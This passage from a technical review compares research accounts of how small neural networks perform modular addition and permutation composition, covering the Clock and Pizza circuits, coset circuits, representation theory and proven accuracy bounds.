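In the networks that Yip and colleagues trained, the doubled frequencies matter more. The Clock formula fitted the logits of their main network better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network had constant attention. For the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the Pizza formula fitted better, with 0.99 against 0.85. The doubled frequencies had strengthened the weak logits for opposite pairs. A network can therefore carry out the Pizza steps and still produce logits that look like the Clock's. The two studies may differ here because Zhong and colleagues set weight decay to 2 and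 Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01.

### Two measures for telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues needed a way to classify many networks automatically, so they defined two measures.

Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect a logit in the same way. It is the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b, averaged over a sample of 100 choices of a, b and c, where E_a and E_b are the embeddings and Q is the logit for answer c on the inputs a and b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so its two gradients are identical and their similarity is 1. For an exact Clock the similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages to zero over all pairs.

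Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit for the right answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of this logit over all pairs with the same difference, averaged over all possible differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference, as in the Pizza, and close to 1 if the difference explains none of the logit's variation.

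| Measure | Model A (Pizza, constant attention) | Model B (Clock, standard attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

According to Zhong and colleagues, distance irrelevance is typically between 0 and 0.4 for the Pizza algorithm and between 0.4 and 1 for the Clock algorithm. They treat low distance irrelevance as the main sign of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock.

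Both measures have limits. Model A's architecture alone nearly guarantees a high gradient symmetricity, because the model adds the two embeddings before its hidden layer and only a shortcut around the attention layer treats a and b differently. Model B's value of 33.36% is well above the zero expected from an exact Clock, which suggests that part of Model B's computation is symmetric too. Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact Clock, which gives the right answer the same logit for every pair and so makes both standard deviations in the ratio zero. The value for a real Clock network therefore reflects its deviations from the algorithm.

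### Isolating one circle at a time

For the circle-isolation test, Zhong and colleagues found the principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. In both models, each successive pair of components contained one circle. The researchers then replaced the embeddings with versions that kept only some of the circles and ran the rest of the network unchanged.

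With a single circle, Model A answered 32.8% of sums correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts when the points for a and b are nearly opposite. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. With three circles, Model B reached 100%, while the paper reports both 91.4% and 99.7% for Model A without explaining the difference. With all six circles, including the accompanying ones, Model A also reached 100%.

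The researchers also compared all the logits produced by each of Model A's three main circles alone with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained just over 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. This is better evidence than the fit to a complete network's logits, because no other circle can compensate for the weak pairs. When one of Model B's circles was isolated, the logit for the right answer varied with a + b, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the Clock's final scoring step becomes imperfect when the other circles are missing.

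### Changing the amount of attention

To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained networks between the two attention settings. They replaced each attention matrix M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. A rate of 0 gives constant attention, as in Model A, and a rate of 1 gives standard attention, as in Model B. They drew α at random for each run and kept only the networks that reached 100% accuracy on the held-out sums.

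Among one-layer networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly produced Pizza-like measurements and high rates mostly produced Clock-like ones, with a clear transition between them. As network width increased from 32 to 512, the transition moved to higher attention rates. "The Clock and the Pizza" attributes this shift to the linear layers gaining capacity as the network widens, while each head's attention weights remain single numbers.

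The attention rate is a setting, not a weight, so averaging the weights of Model A and Model B doesn't determine which kind of attention the averaged network should use. A loss barrier between them could partly reflect that choice. The trend with width suggested a way to get a Pizza without changing the attention rate. Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with standard attention, and after several tries obtained one with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Standard attention therefore allows Pizza-like networks, although this is a single example and much wider than Model B.

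Some networks near the transition had measurements between those typical of Clocks and Pizzas. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these networks may be hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. The two measures average over the whole network, so an intermediate value could also come from a single circuit that fits neither description exactly. Telling these cases apart would require isolating the circles.

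### Networks without clear circles

These results cover a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. To select networks with circular embeddings, they checked how closely each of the first four principal components followed a single wave, and required an average score of at least 99.5%. Of the accurate one-layer networks, 34.31% passed, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the other networks had embeddings arranged along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left those networks' algorithms for later work.

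The remaining 65.69% of one-layer networks may still have used the Clock or Pizza algorithm, because the strict threshold can reject a network whose embeddings consist of circles. For example, if two circles are equally large, the principal components can mix their frequencies, so that no component follows a single wave.

Nanda and colleagues used a different test and reached a different conclusion. They looked for a few dominant frequencies in the output weights and checked how well these explained the logits. They found some version of the Clock in every network that generalized after training with weight decay, including networks with two layers. But all these networks had standard attention, and the researchers were not testing for a Pizza.

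## Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms or one

Comparing a Clock network with a Pizza network can show whether loss barriers reflect different algorithms only if the two networks use different algorithms. Two overlapping teams dispute that they do, in papers from 2025. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat the Clock and the Pizza as two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that the Clock circuit does not arise in practice.

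Both papers defend universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues write in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the discovery of two circuits was influential because it suggested that circuits in larger models could be much harder to identify than expected.

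### Simple neurons and remapping

McCracken and colleagues start from single hidden neurons. The input to a simple neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of the same frequency k:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where w = 2πk/p.

The phases φ and ψ determine which values of a and b activate the neuron most. Its weights to the logits follow a third wave, cos(wc + φ + ψ), so a neuron that peaks at a = 3 and b = 5 adds the most to the logit for 8.

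Plots of neurons with different frequencies look unrelated. Remapping makes them comparable by changing the order of the numbers. For example, with p = 59 and k = 15, going from a to a + 4 takes the wave through (15 × 4)/59 = 60/59 turns, which is one full turn and 1/59 of another. Listing the numbers in the order 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on therefore turns a wave with 15 cycles into a wave with one.

McCracken and colleagues remapped neurons from three networks: Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network (Model A), their Clock network (Model B), and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has hidden layers but no attention. The resulting curves looked alike. Any single-frequency wave would look like this after remapping, so the resemblance shows only that all three networks contain neurons with single-frequency activations.

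A replacement test provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained ten MLPs at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the inputs to the hidden neurons with fitted waves. In a large share of these settings, all ten networks kept 100% accuracy. In transformers, simple neurons described the first hidden layer well, but describing later layers also required waves in a + b, the quantity that the Clock computes.

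### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

A neuron with frequency 11 in a network that adds modulo 66 responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6, because each step of 6 takes its wave through exactly one turn. The multiples of 6 form a subgroup, so adding any two of them modulo 66 gives another. Shifted copies of this subgroup, such as 1, 7, 13, ..., are its cosets. If the modulus is 67, each step of 6 takes the wave through only 66/67 of a turn, so the neuron responds similarly to these numbers but not identically. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers reached by a run of such steps an approximate coset.

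Their account builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the approximate version, each frequency raises the logits of a set of similar answers, and the summed logits are highest for the answer that belongs to every set. The account does not specify how the neurons find each set, so both the Clock and the Pizza fit it. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

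This account excludes little. An approximate coset can contain any number of steps, so the positive half of any wave qualifies. The paper acknowledges that every neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies its theorem about approximate cosets, so the theorem adds little to the finding that neurons have such responses.

The evidence that networks favor exact cosets is also mixed. McCracken and colleagues found such a preference modulo 66. But across 100,000 MLPs trained modulo 91 (7 × 13), the frequencies were about evenly distributed, as they were modulo the prime 89.

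The paper also attributes the looping curves that Zhong and colleagues found in some embeddings to pairing principal components that have different frequencies. In a network trained modulo 91, two components with different frequencies produced a looping curve, while two with the same frequency produced a circle. Some networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside as non-circular may therefore contain ordinary circles.

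### How many frequencies each architecture learns

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. They assume that it picks m frequencies at random and that each adds cos w(a + b − c) to the logit for c. With probability at least ρ, the right answer then leads every other answer by more than δm if

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

With ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this reduces to m > ln p, or about 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113. The derivation relies on several approximations and assumes logits of the Clock's form, which lack the Pizza's dependence on a − b, so the result is a rough guide for Pizza networks.

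Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn many more frequencies than this. These networks have no separate embedding table, and each input number is a list of p entries, all zero except for a single 1. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2025), He, Wang and colleagues trained such a network with 512 hidden neurons and found that it learned every possible frequency.

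| Network | Modulus | Possible frequencies | Frequencies learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, one-hot inputs (He and colleagues) | 23 | 11 | 11 |
| One hidden layer, one-hot inputs (McCracken and colleagues) | 59 to 66 | 29 to 33 | all |
| One-layer transformer, standard attention (Nanda and colleagues, as summarized by McCracken and colleagues) | 113 | 56 | 3 to 8 |
| One-layer transformer, constant attention (Yip and colleagues) | 59 | 29 | mostly 3 to 5 |

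Adding a trainable embedding table or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number of frequencies a network uses. With trainable embeddings, the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, which McCracken and colleagues checked for moduli up to 4,013 in transformers and 4,999 in MLPs. They don't know why the change occurs. By this measure, networks with constant and standard attention look similar, while shallow networks with one-hot inputs differ from both.

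### Equal phases and independent phases

The main theorem in the paper by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concerns all the simple neurons of one frequency in the first hidden layer. Suppose that φ = ψ in every neuron. The addition formulas give

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Every neuron's input is then a weighted sum of the same two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and when plotted for all pairs (a, b), they fill out a disc.

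If φ and ψ vary independently, the neurons' inputs mix four quantities: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These give the positions of a and b on two separate circles, which together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the cosines together and the sines together reduces the four coordinates to two, which flattens the torus into the disc.

Under the theorem, any difference between the phases, however small, gives a torus, so the theorem is of little use when phases are nearly equal. The same formulas imply that when a neuron's phases differ by δ, a share cos²(δ/2) of its input's variance still lies in the disc's two directions. That share is about 99% for a difference of 11° and 75% for a difference of 60°.

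The gap also affects the logits. The input to a simple neuron equals

2 cos([w(a − b) + φ − ψ]/2) · cos([w(a + b) + φ + ψ]/2).

When the two phases are equal, the first cosine is the same in every neuron. Its absolute value is the Pizza's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. When the gap between the two phases varies across neurons, a pair that barely activates one neuron can strongly activate another. If the gaps are evenly spread around the whole circle, the factor averages 2/π, or about 0.64, for every pair. The logits then have the Clock's form even if the network has no attention.

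A continuous range connects these cases. If the gaps are evenly spread up to 60° either way, the average factor for opposite points rises from 0 to 0.26, while for identical numbers it falls only from 1 to 0.95. These figures assume that the neurons at each gap cover all values of φ + ψ evenly.

In the network that He and colleagues studied, both inputs use the same weights, so the phases are equal by construction. For their analysis, they replaced the ReLU with squaring, which left the trained network's accuracy at 100%. The factor then becomes cos²(w(a − b)/2), and spreading the phases cannot remove it. Summing over all frequencies gives the right answer a peak twice as high as the two false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 17 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer is 3 and the false peaks are at 11 and 18. A network with equal phases can therefore still add correctly if it uses enough frequencies.

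### The phases that trained networks learn

To see which phases occur in practice, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained four kinds of network with one hidden layer to add modulo 59. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with standard attention. The other two were MLPs, one that added the embeddings of a and b and one that concatenated them. The main text gives the number of networks as 703, which according to the appendices is the number of each kind, for a total of 2,812.

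For each neuron, the researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. A neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b. All the neurons in the adding MLPs peaked there. In both transformers, the peaks clustered near a = b with some spread, and in the concatenating MLPs they were widely scattered.

The researchers compared these distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is close to zero when two distributions match. The table gives this distance for the peak locations and for the two measures that Zhong and colleagues introduced. Each comparison uses its own scale, so the values are only roughly comparable.

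| Networks compared | Peak locations | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and standard attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding MLP and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding MLP and standard attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Concatenating MLP and constant attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Concatenating MLP and standard attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
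| Adding and concatenating MLPs | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The distance between the two transformers is small but statistically significant, and its small size is the main statistical evidence that they learn the same representation. A figure caption in the paper gives this distance as 0.024 instead of 0.034, which does not affect the ranking.

The transformers' similarity to the adding MLP is less clear. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured how far each neuron's center of activity lay from the line a = b. On that measure, the two transformers were 0.05 apart but 0.75 to 0.77 from the adding MLP, slightly farther than from the concatenating one. In the main text, the researchers describe the transformers and the adding MLP as nearly the same, but in an appendix they conclude that the transformers are far from vector addition.

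Training settings also complicate the comparison. The two kinds of transformer had different learning rates and weight penalties, and Zhong and colleagues had used much stronger weight decay, so the comparison may not apply to the networks behind the original claim.

The researchers also used Betti numbers, which count the holes in a shape. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed void. They examined 100 networks of each kind at each depth from one to three layers. In the first layer, both transformers and the adding MLP mostly produced discs, while the concatenating MLP produced tori. In later layers, the transformers and the adding MLP produced discs or circles, while the concatenating MLP went directly from tori to circles.

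These counts confirm the phase results, but they are coarse. The method sometimes reported a disc where the researchers found a small hole when they inspected it by hand. A weak extra signal from attention could also leave the number of holes unchanged.

### Why the concatenating network stands apart

The concatenating MLP has separate first-layer weights for a and b, so its neurons can easily have different phases. Its torus has no point where all the neurons' inputs are zero, and each group of neurons is about equally active for every pair. The calculation with evenly spread gaps explains why this removes the weakness at opposite points.

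Zhong and colleagues had already noticed this difference between networks that concatenate the embeddings and networks that add them, and called it radical. Their concatenating networks usually had very high distance irrelevance. Giving an adding network separate embedding tables for a and b changed little, even though these also allow different phases. The difference therefore seems to depend on both the phases the architecture allows and the solutions training favors.

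High distance irrelevance does not show that attention has multiplied the inputs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990 for networks trained modulo 31. Adding the Pizza formula to a fit of their logits raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. The networks' outputs therefore lack the Pizza's factor, but either multiplication or independent phases could remove it.

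The same paper shows why a good fit to one formula is weak evidence that a network follows it. The Clock and Pizza formulas each explain 81% of the other's variance, which matches the exact value of 8/π² for evenly spread inputs. A network that follows one formula can therefore fit the other fairly well.

### Whether the Clock circuit occurs

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They use "Clock" to mean a circuit in which attention produces the point at the angle w(a + b) before the hidden neurons receive their input. If the hidden neurons are simple, the circuit cannot be a Clock in this sense, because each neuron receives a function of a plus a function of b, and no combination of such sums equals cos w(a + b). The conclusion therefore depends on how fully simple neurons describe the first hidden layer.

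To check it on the original networks, the researchers downloaded Model A and Model B and examined frequency 17 in Model A and frequency 21 in Model B. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the hidden neurons' inputs, and the pairs formed a disc. Both groups of neurons were most active when a was close to b. This is strong evidence that Model B has a Pizza-like first-layer representation, at least at frequency 21.

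However, it does not explain the result of the circle-isolation test, in which Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. If Model B's neurons received only a disc, the model should fail on nearly opposite numbers, as Model A did. Some small part of the neurons' input may therefore matter more than its share of the variance suggests.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues identify a candidate. In transformers with standard attention, a few neurons in the first hidden layer combine the simple wave with a wave in a + b. The researchers describe attention as a weak nonlinearity that produces some of this signal, but not enough for every neuron. They do not report removing the signal to see how much the answers depend on it. The replacement test by McCracken and colleagues suggests that many transformers can answer correctly without it, but that test measured accuracy, which can stay at 100% while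 the logits and the loss change.

The teams also disagree partly because they expect the multiplication to happen in different places. Zhong and colleagues emphasized attention, but in the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the hidden neurons had to compute the products at three of the five frequencies. Yip and colleagues likewise say that the Clock's hidden layer multiplies its inputs. A disc at the input to that layer is compatible with a Clock if the hidden neurons complete the multiplication, but not if attention does it alone.

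### What the original measures still separate

Gradient symmetricity still separates the two attention settings, with a distance of 0.775. The appendix's table labels this a very strong difference, but the accompanying text calls the distance between the transformers small. The separation is incomplete because networks with standard attention cover a wide range, and some overlap with those with constant attention. Neither measure can classify every network correctly.

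Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the two measures only detect whether φ and ψ differ. For distance irrelevance, this is supported by how phase gaps change the Pizza's factor. But the gaps also determine which sums have weak logits, so networks with different gaps compute differently, even if one calls this a variation within a single algorithm.

The difference can also develop gradually. In a network with standard attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern appear in the logits early in training and later fade. If there were a sharp boundary between the two algorithms, it would have to fall within that run.

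### How the answer depends on the level of description

Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by its output pattern, explicitly not by the circuit that produces it. They show that any function that is symmetric in a and b and linear in their sines and cosines contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues instead classify networks by the inputs to the first hidden layer. The two definitions can lead to different labels for the same network. For example, the main network that Yip and colleagues studied carries out the Pizza steps but has Clock-like logits.

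McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" for the whole network's strategy, while earlier studies used it for the computation at a single frequency. They acknowledge that networks can share a strategy and still differ in their lower-level mechanisms, so their claim is compatible with Clock and Pizza being separate circuits.

In *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make the stronger claim that Clock and Pizza circuits are equivalent representations because their topology and geometry match. But matching shapes at one layer do not show that later layers use them in the same way. The longer paper by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also proposes that all four architectures approximate the same map from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers. But this map is modular addition itself, expressed as geometry, so any network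 that places its inputs and answers on circles and adds correctly must approximate it, whatever algorithm it uses.

Any answer seems to require choosing a level of abstraction. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to test whether two models implement the same algorithm without first describing it, and finds that defining "the same algorithm" without a level of abstraction leads to pathological results. Later work does not always choose between the accounts. *The Discrete-Log Clock* treats the Clock and Pizza as separate algorithms but also cites the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as unifying them.

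## Competing accounts of how networks compose group elements

Modular addition is a special case of group composition. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third. The rule must be associative, one element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a group under addition modulo p, and so do the permutations (reorderings) of a few objects. In 2023 and 2024, three teams trained almost identical small networks to combine permutations of five objects, and each gave a different account of how the networks did it.

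### Permutations, representations and cosets

The group S3 consists of the six permutations of three objects in positions 1, 2 and 3. One of them, e, changes nothing. Three are swaps, written (12), (13) and (23). The other two are the rotations r and r². The rotation r moves the object in position 1 to 2, the one in 2 to 3 and the one in 3 to 1, and r² does the reverse.

The product ab means doing b first and then a. For example, (12)(23) = r but (23)(12) = r², so the order matters, unlike in modular addition.

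A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. To build one for S3, put the three positions at the corners of an equilateral triangle centered on the origin, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. Each permutation then acts as a rotation or reflection of the triangle. With the rows of each matrix separated by a semicolon, the product (12)(23) = r becomes

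[−0.5, 0.87; 0.87, 0.5] × [1, 0; 0, −1] = [−0.5, −0.87; 0.87, −0.5],

and the matrix on the right is a rotation by 120°.

This representation is irreducible, meaning it does not split into smaller ones, because no line through the center stays in place under all six matrices. S3 has two other irreducible representations, which both assign a single number to each element. The trivial one always assigns 1. The sign representation assigns 1 to e, r and r², which take an even number of swaps, and −1 to the three swaps. In modular addition with an odd modulus, every irreducible representation except the trivial one is a set of rotations at one frequency.

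Cosets partition the elements in another way. The permutations in the subgroup {e, (12)} fix position 3. Its left cosets, {e, (12)}, {(13), r} and {(23), r²}, sort the permutations by where they send the object in position 3. Its right cosets, {e, (12)}, {(13), r²} and {(23), r}, sort them by which object ends up in position 3.

### Composition by multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to compose elements of S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. Their main network has separate embeddings for the two inputs, a and b, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and an output layer. They trained it on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, and it grokked the rest.

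They proposed that the network turns a and b into representation matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each answer c the logit

tr[ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)] = tr ρ(abc⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which occurs when c = ab. For modular addition, the formula gives 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the Clock's logit, so Chughtai and colleagues regard the circuit that Nanda and colleagues found as a special case.

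The main network used two of the seven irreducible representations of S5: the sign representation and the four-dimensional "standard" one, which extends the triangle construction to five objects. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits, and replacing the full logits with them lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the part of the hidden activity that corresponds to ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

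This is strong evidence that the network relies on these representations, but it doesn't show how the network multiplies the matrices. The researchers worked out the multiplication only for the sign representation, where the neurons can use the identity

|s_a + s_b| − |s_a − s_b| = 2s_a s_b

for signs s_a and s_b of ±1. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance.

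The researchers also recovered the standard matrices from the hidden layer almost perfectly. But they had first projected the activity onto the space spanned by the entries of ρ(ab), and any 16 independent signals in that space can be recombined into those entries. The recovery therefore shows that the hidden layer contains the information, but not that the network calculates it by matrix multiplication.

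Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on S5 from different random starts. The sign and standard representations appeared most often, three others less often, and the six-dimensional one never. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Across seven groups, transformers consistently learned fewer representations than networks without attention. The researchers concluded that the networks all learn circuits from the same family, but that which of these circuits a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

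### The coset circuit

Stander, Yu and colleagues (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023) trained 128 networks with the same architecture on S5 and 100 on S6, and reached a different conclusion. They found that the inputs to most neurons take only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

A small example in S3 shows how such neurons can help. Positions 1, 2 and 3 are given the values 2, 0 and −2. To detect whether ab sends the object in position 1 to position 2, a neuron takes the value of the position that a moves to 2 and subtracts the value of the position where b puts that object. The difference is zero exactly when the two positions are the same, and therefore exactly when ab sends 1 to 2. The value from a depends only on which right coset contains a, and the value from b only on which left coset contains b.

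For (12)(23), both positions are 1, so the neuron receives 2 − 2 = 0. A neuron that tests whether the object moves from 1 to 3 receives −2 − 2 = −4, which its ReLU turns into 0, the same output as for a match. Stander and colleagues say that extra neurons make up for the lost information, for example a partner with the opposite signs, which would output 4 here. The output layer uses these signals to rule out answers, and enough of them together identify the permutation.

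By the team's measure, more than 99.2% of the neurons in their networks varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. When the researchers removed the remaining neurons from the 128 S5 networks, accuracy stayed the same in 126 and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two.

They also changed the networks in ways that should damage or preserve a coset circuit. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later repeated these tests on networks trained on addition modulo 53. The integers modulo 53 have no subgroups other than the trivial one and the whole group, so these networks cannot use exact cosets (the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues are defined more loosely).

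| Change to the network | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of a's embedding | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
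| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

The effects go in the same direction in both groups, so the tests do not distinguish a coset circuit from other circuits. Stander and colleagues considered the absolute-value result especially informative because the matrix account does not predict it. Wu and colleagues have a simpler explanation. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the contributions from x cancel across neurons. Using |x| therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which lowers the loss of any network that already answers correctly.

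Stander and colleagues had other reasons for rejecting the matrix account. Apart from the sign representation, they found no matrices stored in the embeddings and no matrix multiplication in the hidden layer. They also showed that counting the cosets shared by ab and c would produce logits that correlate with the traces. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons whose subgroups were related by a relabeling of the objects, the average was −0.2%, even though many of these neurons used the same representation.

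The output-weight correlations are hard to explain if only the representation matters. They show that the matrix account left out structure within each representation, but not that cosets alone explain the computation.

### Vectors that a representation permutes

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but not fully explained how they work together. The missing structure is a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. In S3, these vectors can be the triangle's three corners, u₁, u₂ and u₃. In the standard representation of S5, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

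Each neuron in the proposed circuit corresponds to a pair of these vectors, u_i and u_j, and all the neurons share one direction d. Up to scaling, the neuron's input is

u_j · ρ(a)d − d · ρ(b)u_i,

and its weight to the logit for c is −u_j · ρ(c)u_i. The first term in the input is the coordinate, along d, of the corner that a moves to j. The second is the coordinate of the corner where b puts i. If d points at 30°, the three corners have coordinates proportional to 2, 0 and −2, the values in the coset example. The neuron's weights are therefore combinations of the entries of one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and also constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that a function with both properties must have this form.

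The formula also shows why not every neuron needs a partner with opposite signs. In S3, one neuron for each of the nine pairs is enough. For (12)(23) = r, with the values 2, 0 and −2, the calculation gives these logits:

| Answer c | Trace of the 2 × 2 matrix | Nine-neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|
| r | 2 | 4 |
| (12) | 0 | 1 |
| (23) | 0 | 1 |
| (13) | 0 | −2 |
| e | −1 | −2 |
| r² | −1 | −2 |

Both methods choose r and rank the wrong answers differently, but their logits have a cosine similarity of 0.89. A high correlation with the traces is therefore weak evidence that a network computes them. The circuit's logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which equals e when c is correct, so the correct answer leads the next-best answer by 3 for all 36 inputs.

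The number of vectors may also explain which representations networks learn. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so its size grows with the square of their number. The sign representation is an exception that needs only two neurons and a bias term. The last column below gives each representation's expected share of randomly initialized embedding weights, which is its dimension squared divided by 120.

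| Representation of S5 | Dimension | Fewest vectors | Neurons needed | Share of random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | 13% |
| Five-dimensional, first | 5 | 6 | 36 | 21% |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | 13% |
| Five-dimensional, second | 5 | 12 | 144 | 21% |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | 30% |

According to Wu and colleagues, ranking the representations by number of vectors gives the same order as ranking them by the frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues reported. The match is looser than this suggests, because Chughtai and colleagues describe three of the representations as about equally common. Their networks also had only 128 hidden neurons, which is too few for a complete circuit using the second five-dimensional representation, but some of the networks learned that representation anyway. Those networks must have used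 an incomplete circuit or some other method.

### Turning an explanation into a guaranteed accuracy

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. It then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than that bound, the real network must answer that input correctly. The proven minimum never exceeds the true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong.

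They applied this method to 100 networks trained on S5.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Vector-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given |

The accuracy guaranteed by the vector-set explanation averaged 50.4% but varied widely between networks. It was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, while about half had no useful guarantee. In many of the failures, the direction d varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Networks with a varying direction tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

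The explanation covers a smaller share of the networks trained on some other groups. The same two departures affected 48% of networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5, the group of even permutations of five objects.

The coset account's 0% shows that the account, as Wu and colleagues formalized it, does not determine enough of the network to guarantee its answers, but the account could still be true. Stander and colleagues did not specify the exact output weights or the role of the bias term, so the program had to assume the worst about both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

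### A theory of how training selects representations

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extend their earlier analysis of modular addition to all finite groups. They study a network with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation, trained on every pair of group elements. Training first adjusts the directions of the weights, with their scale held small and fixed, and then adjusts only the scale.

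A theorem shows that, from almost any random start, each neuron settles on one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The proof uses an approximation to the loss that holds while the logits are small. A neuron could combine the entries of a d × d representation matrix in d² independent ways, but training reduces each combination to a single pair of vectors and aligns the input and output weights with each other. Wu and colleagues had measured both patterns in ReLU networks.

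The theorem does not require the vectors to come from a finite set, so it does not explain the coset pattern. For commutative groups whose only self-conjugate representation is the trivial one, such as addition modulo an odd number, He and colleagues prove that very wide networks learn all the nontrivial representations equally often, with phases spread evenly around the circle. They also prove that these networks answer every input correctly. For other groups, the evidence for perfect accuracy comes from experiments. The theory also does not cover training on only part of the table, so it does not explain grokking.

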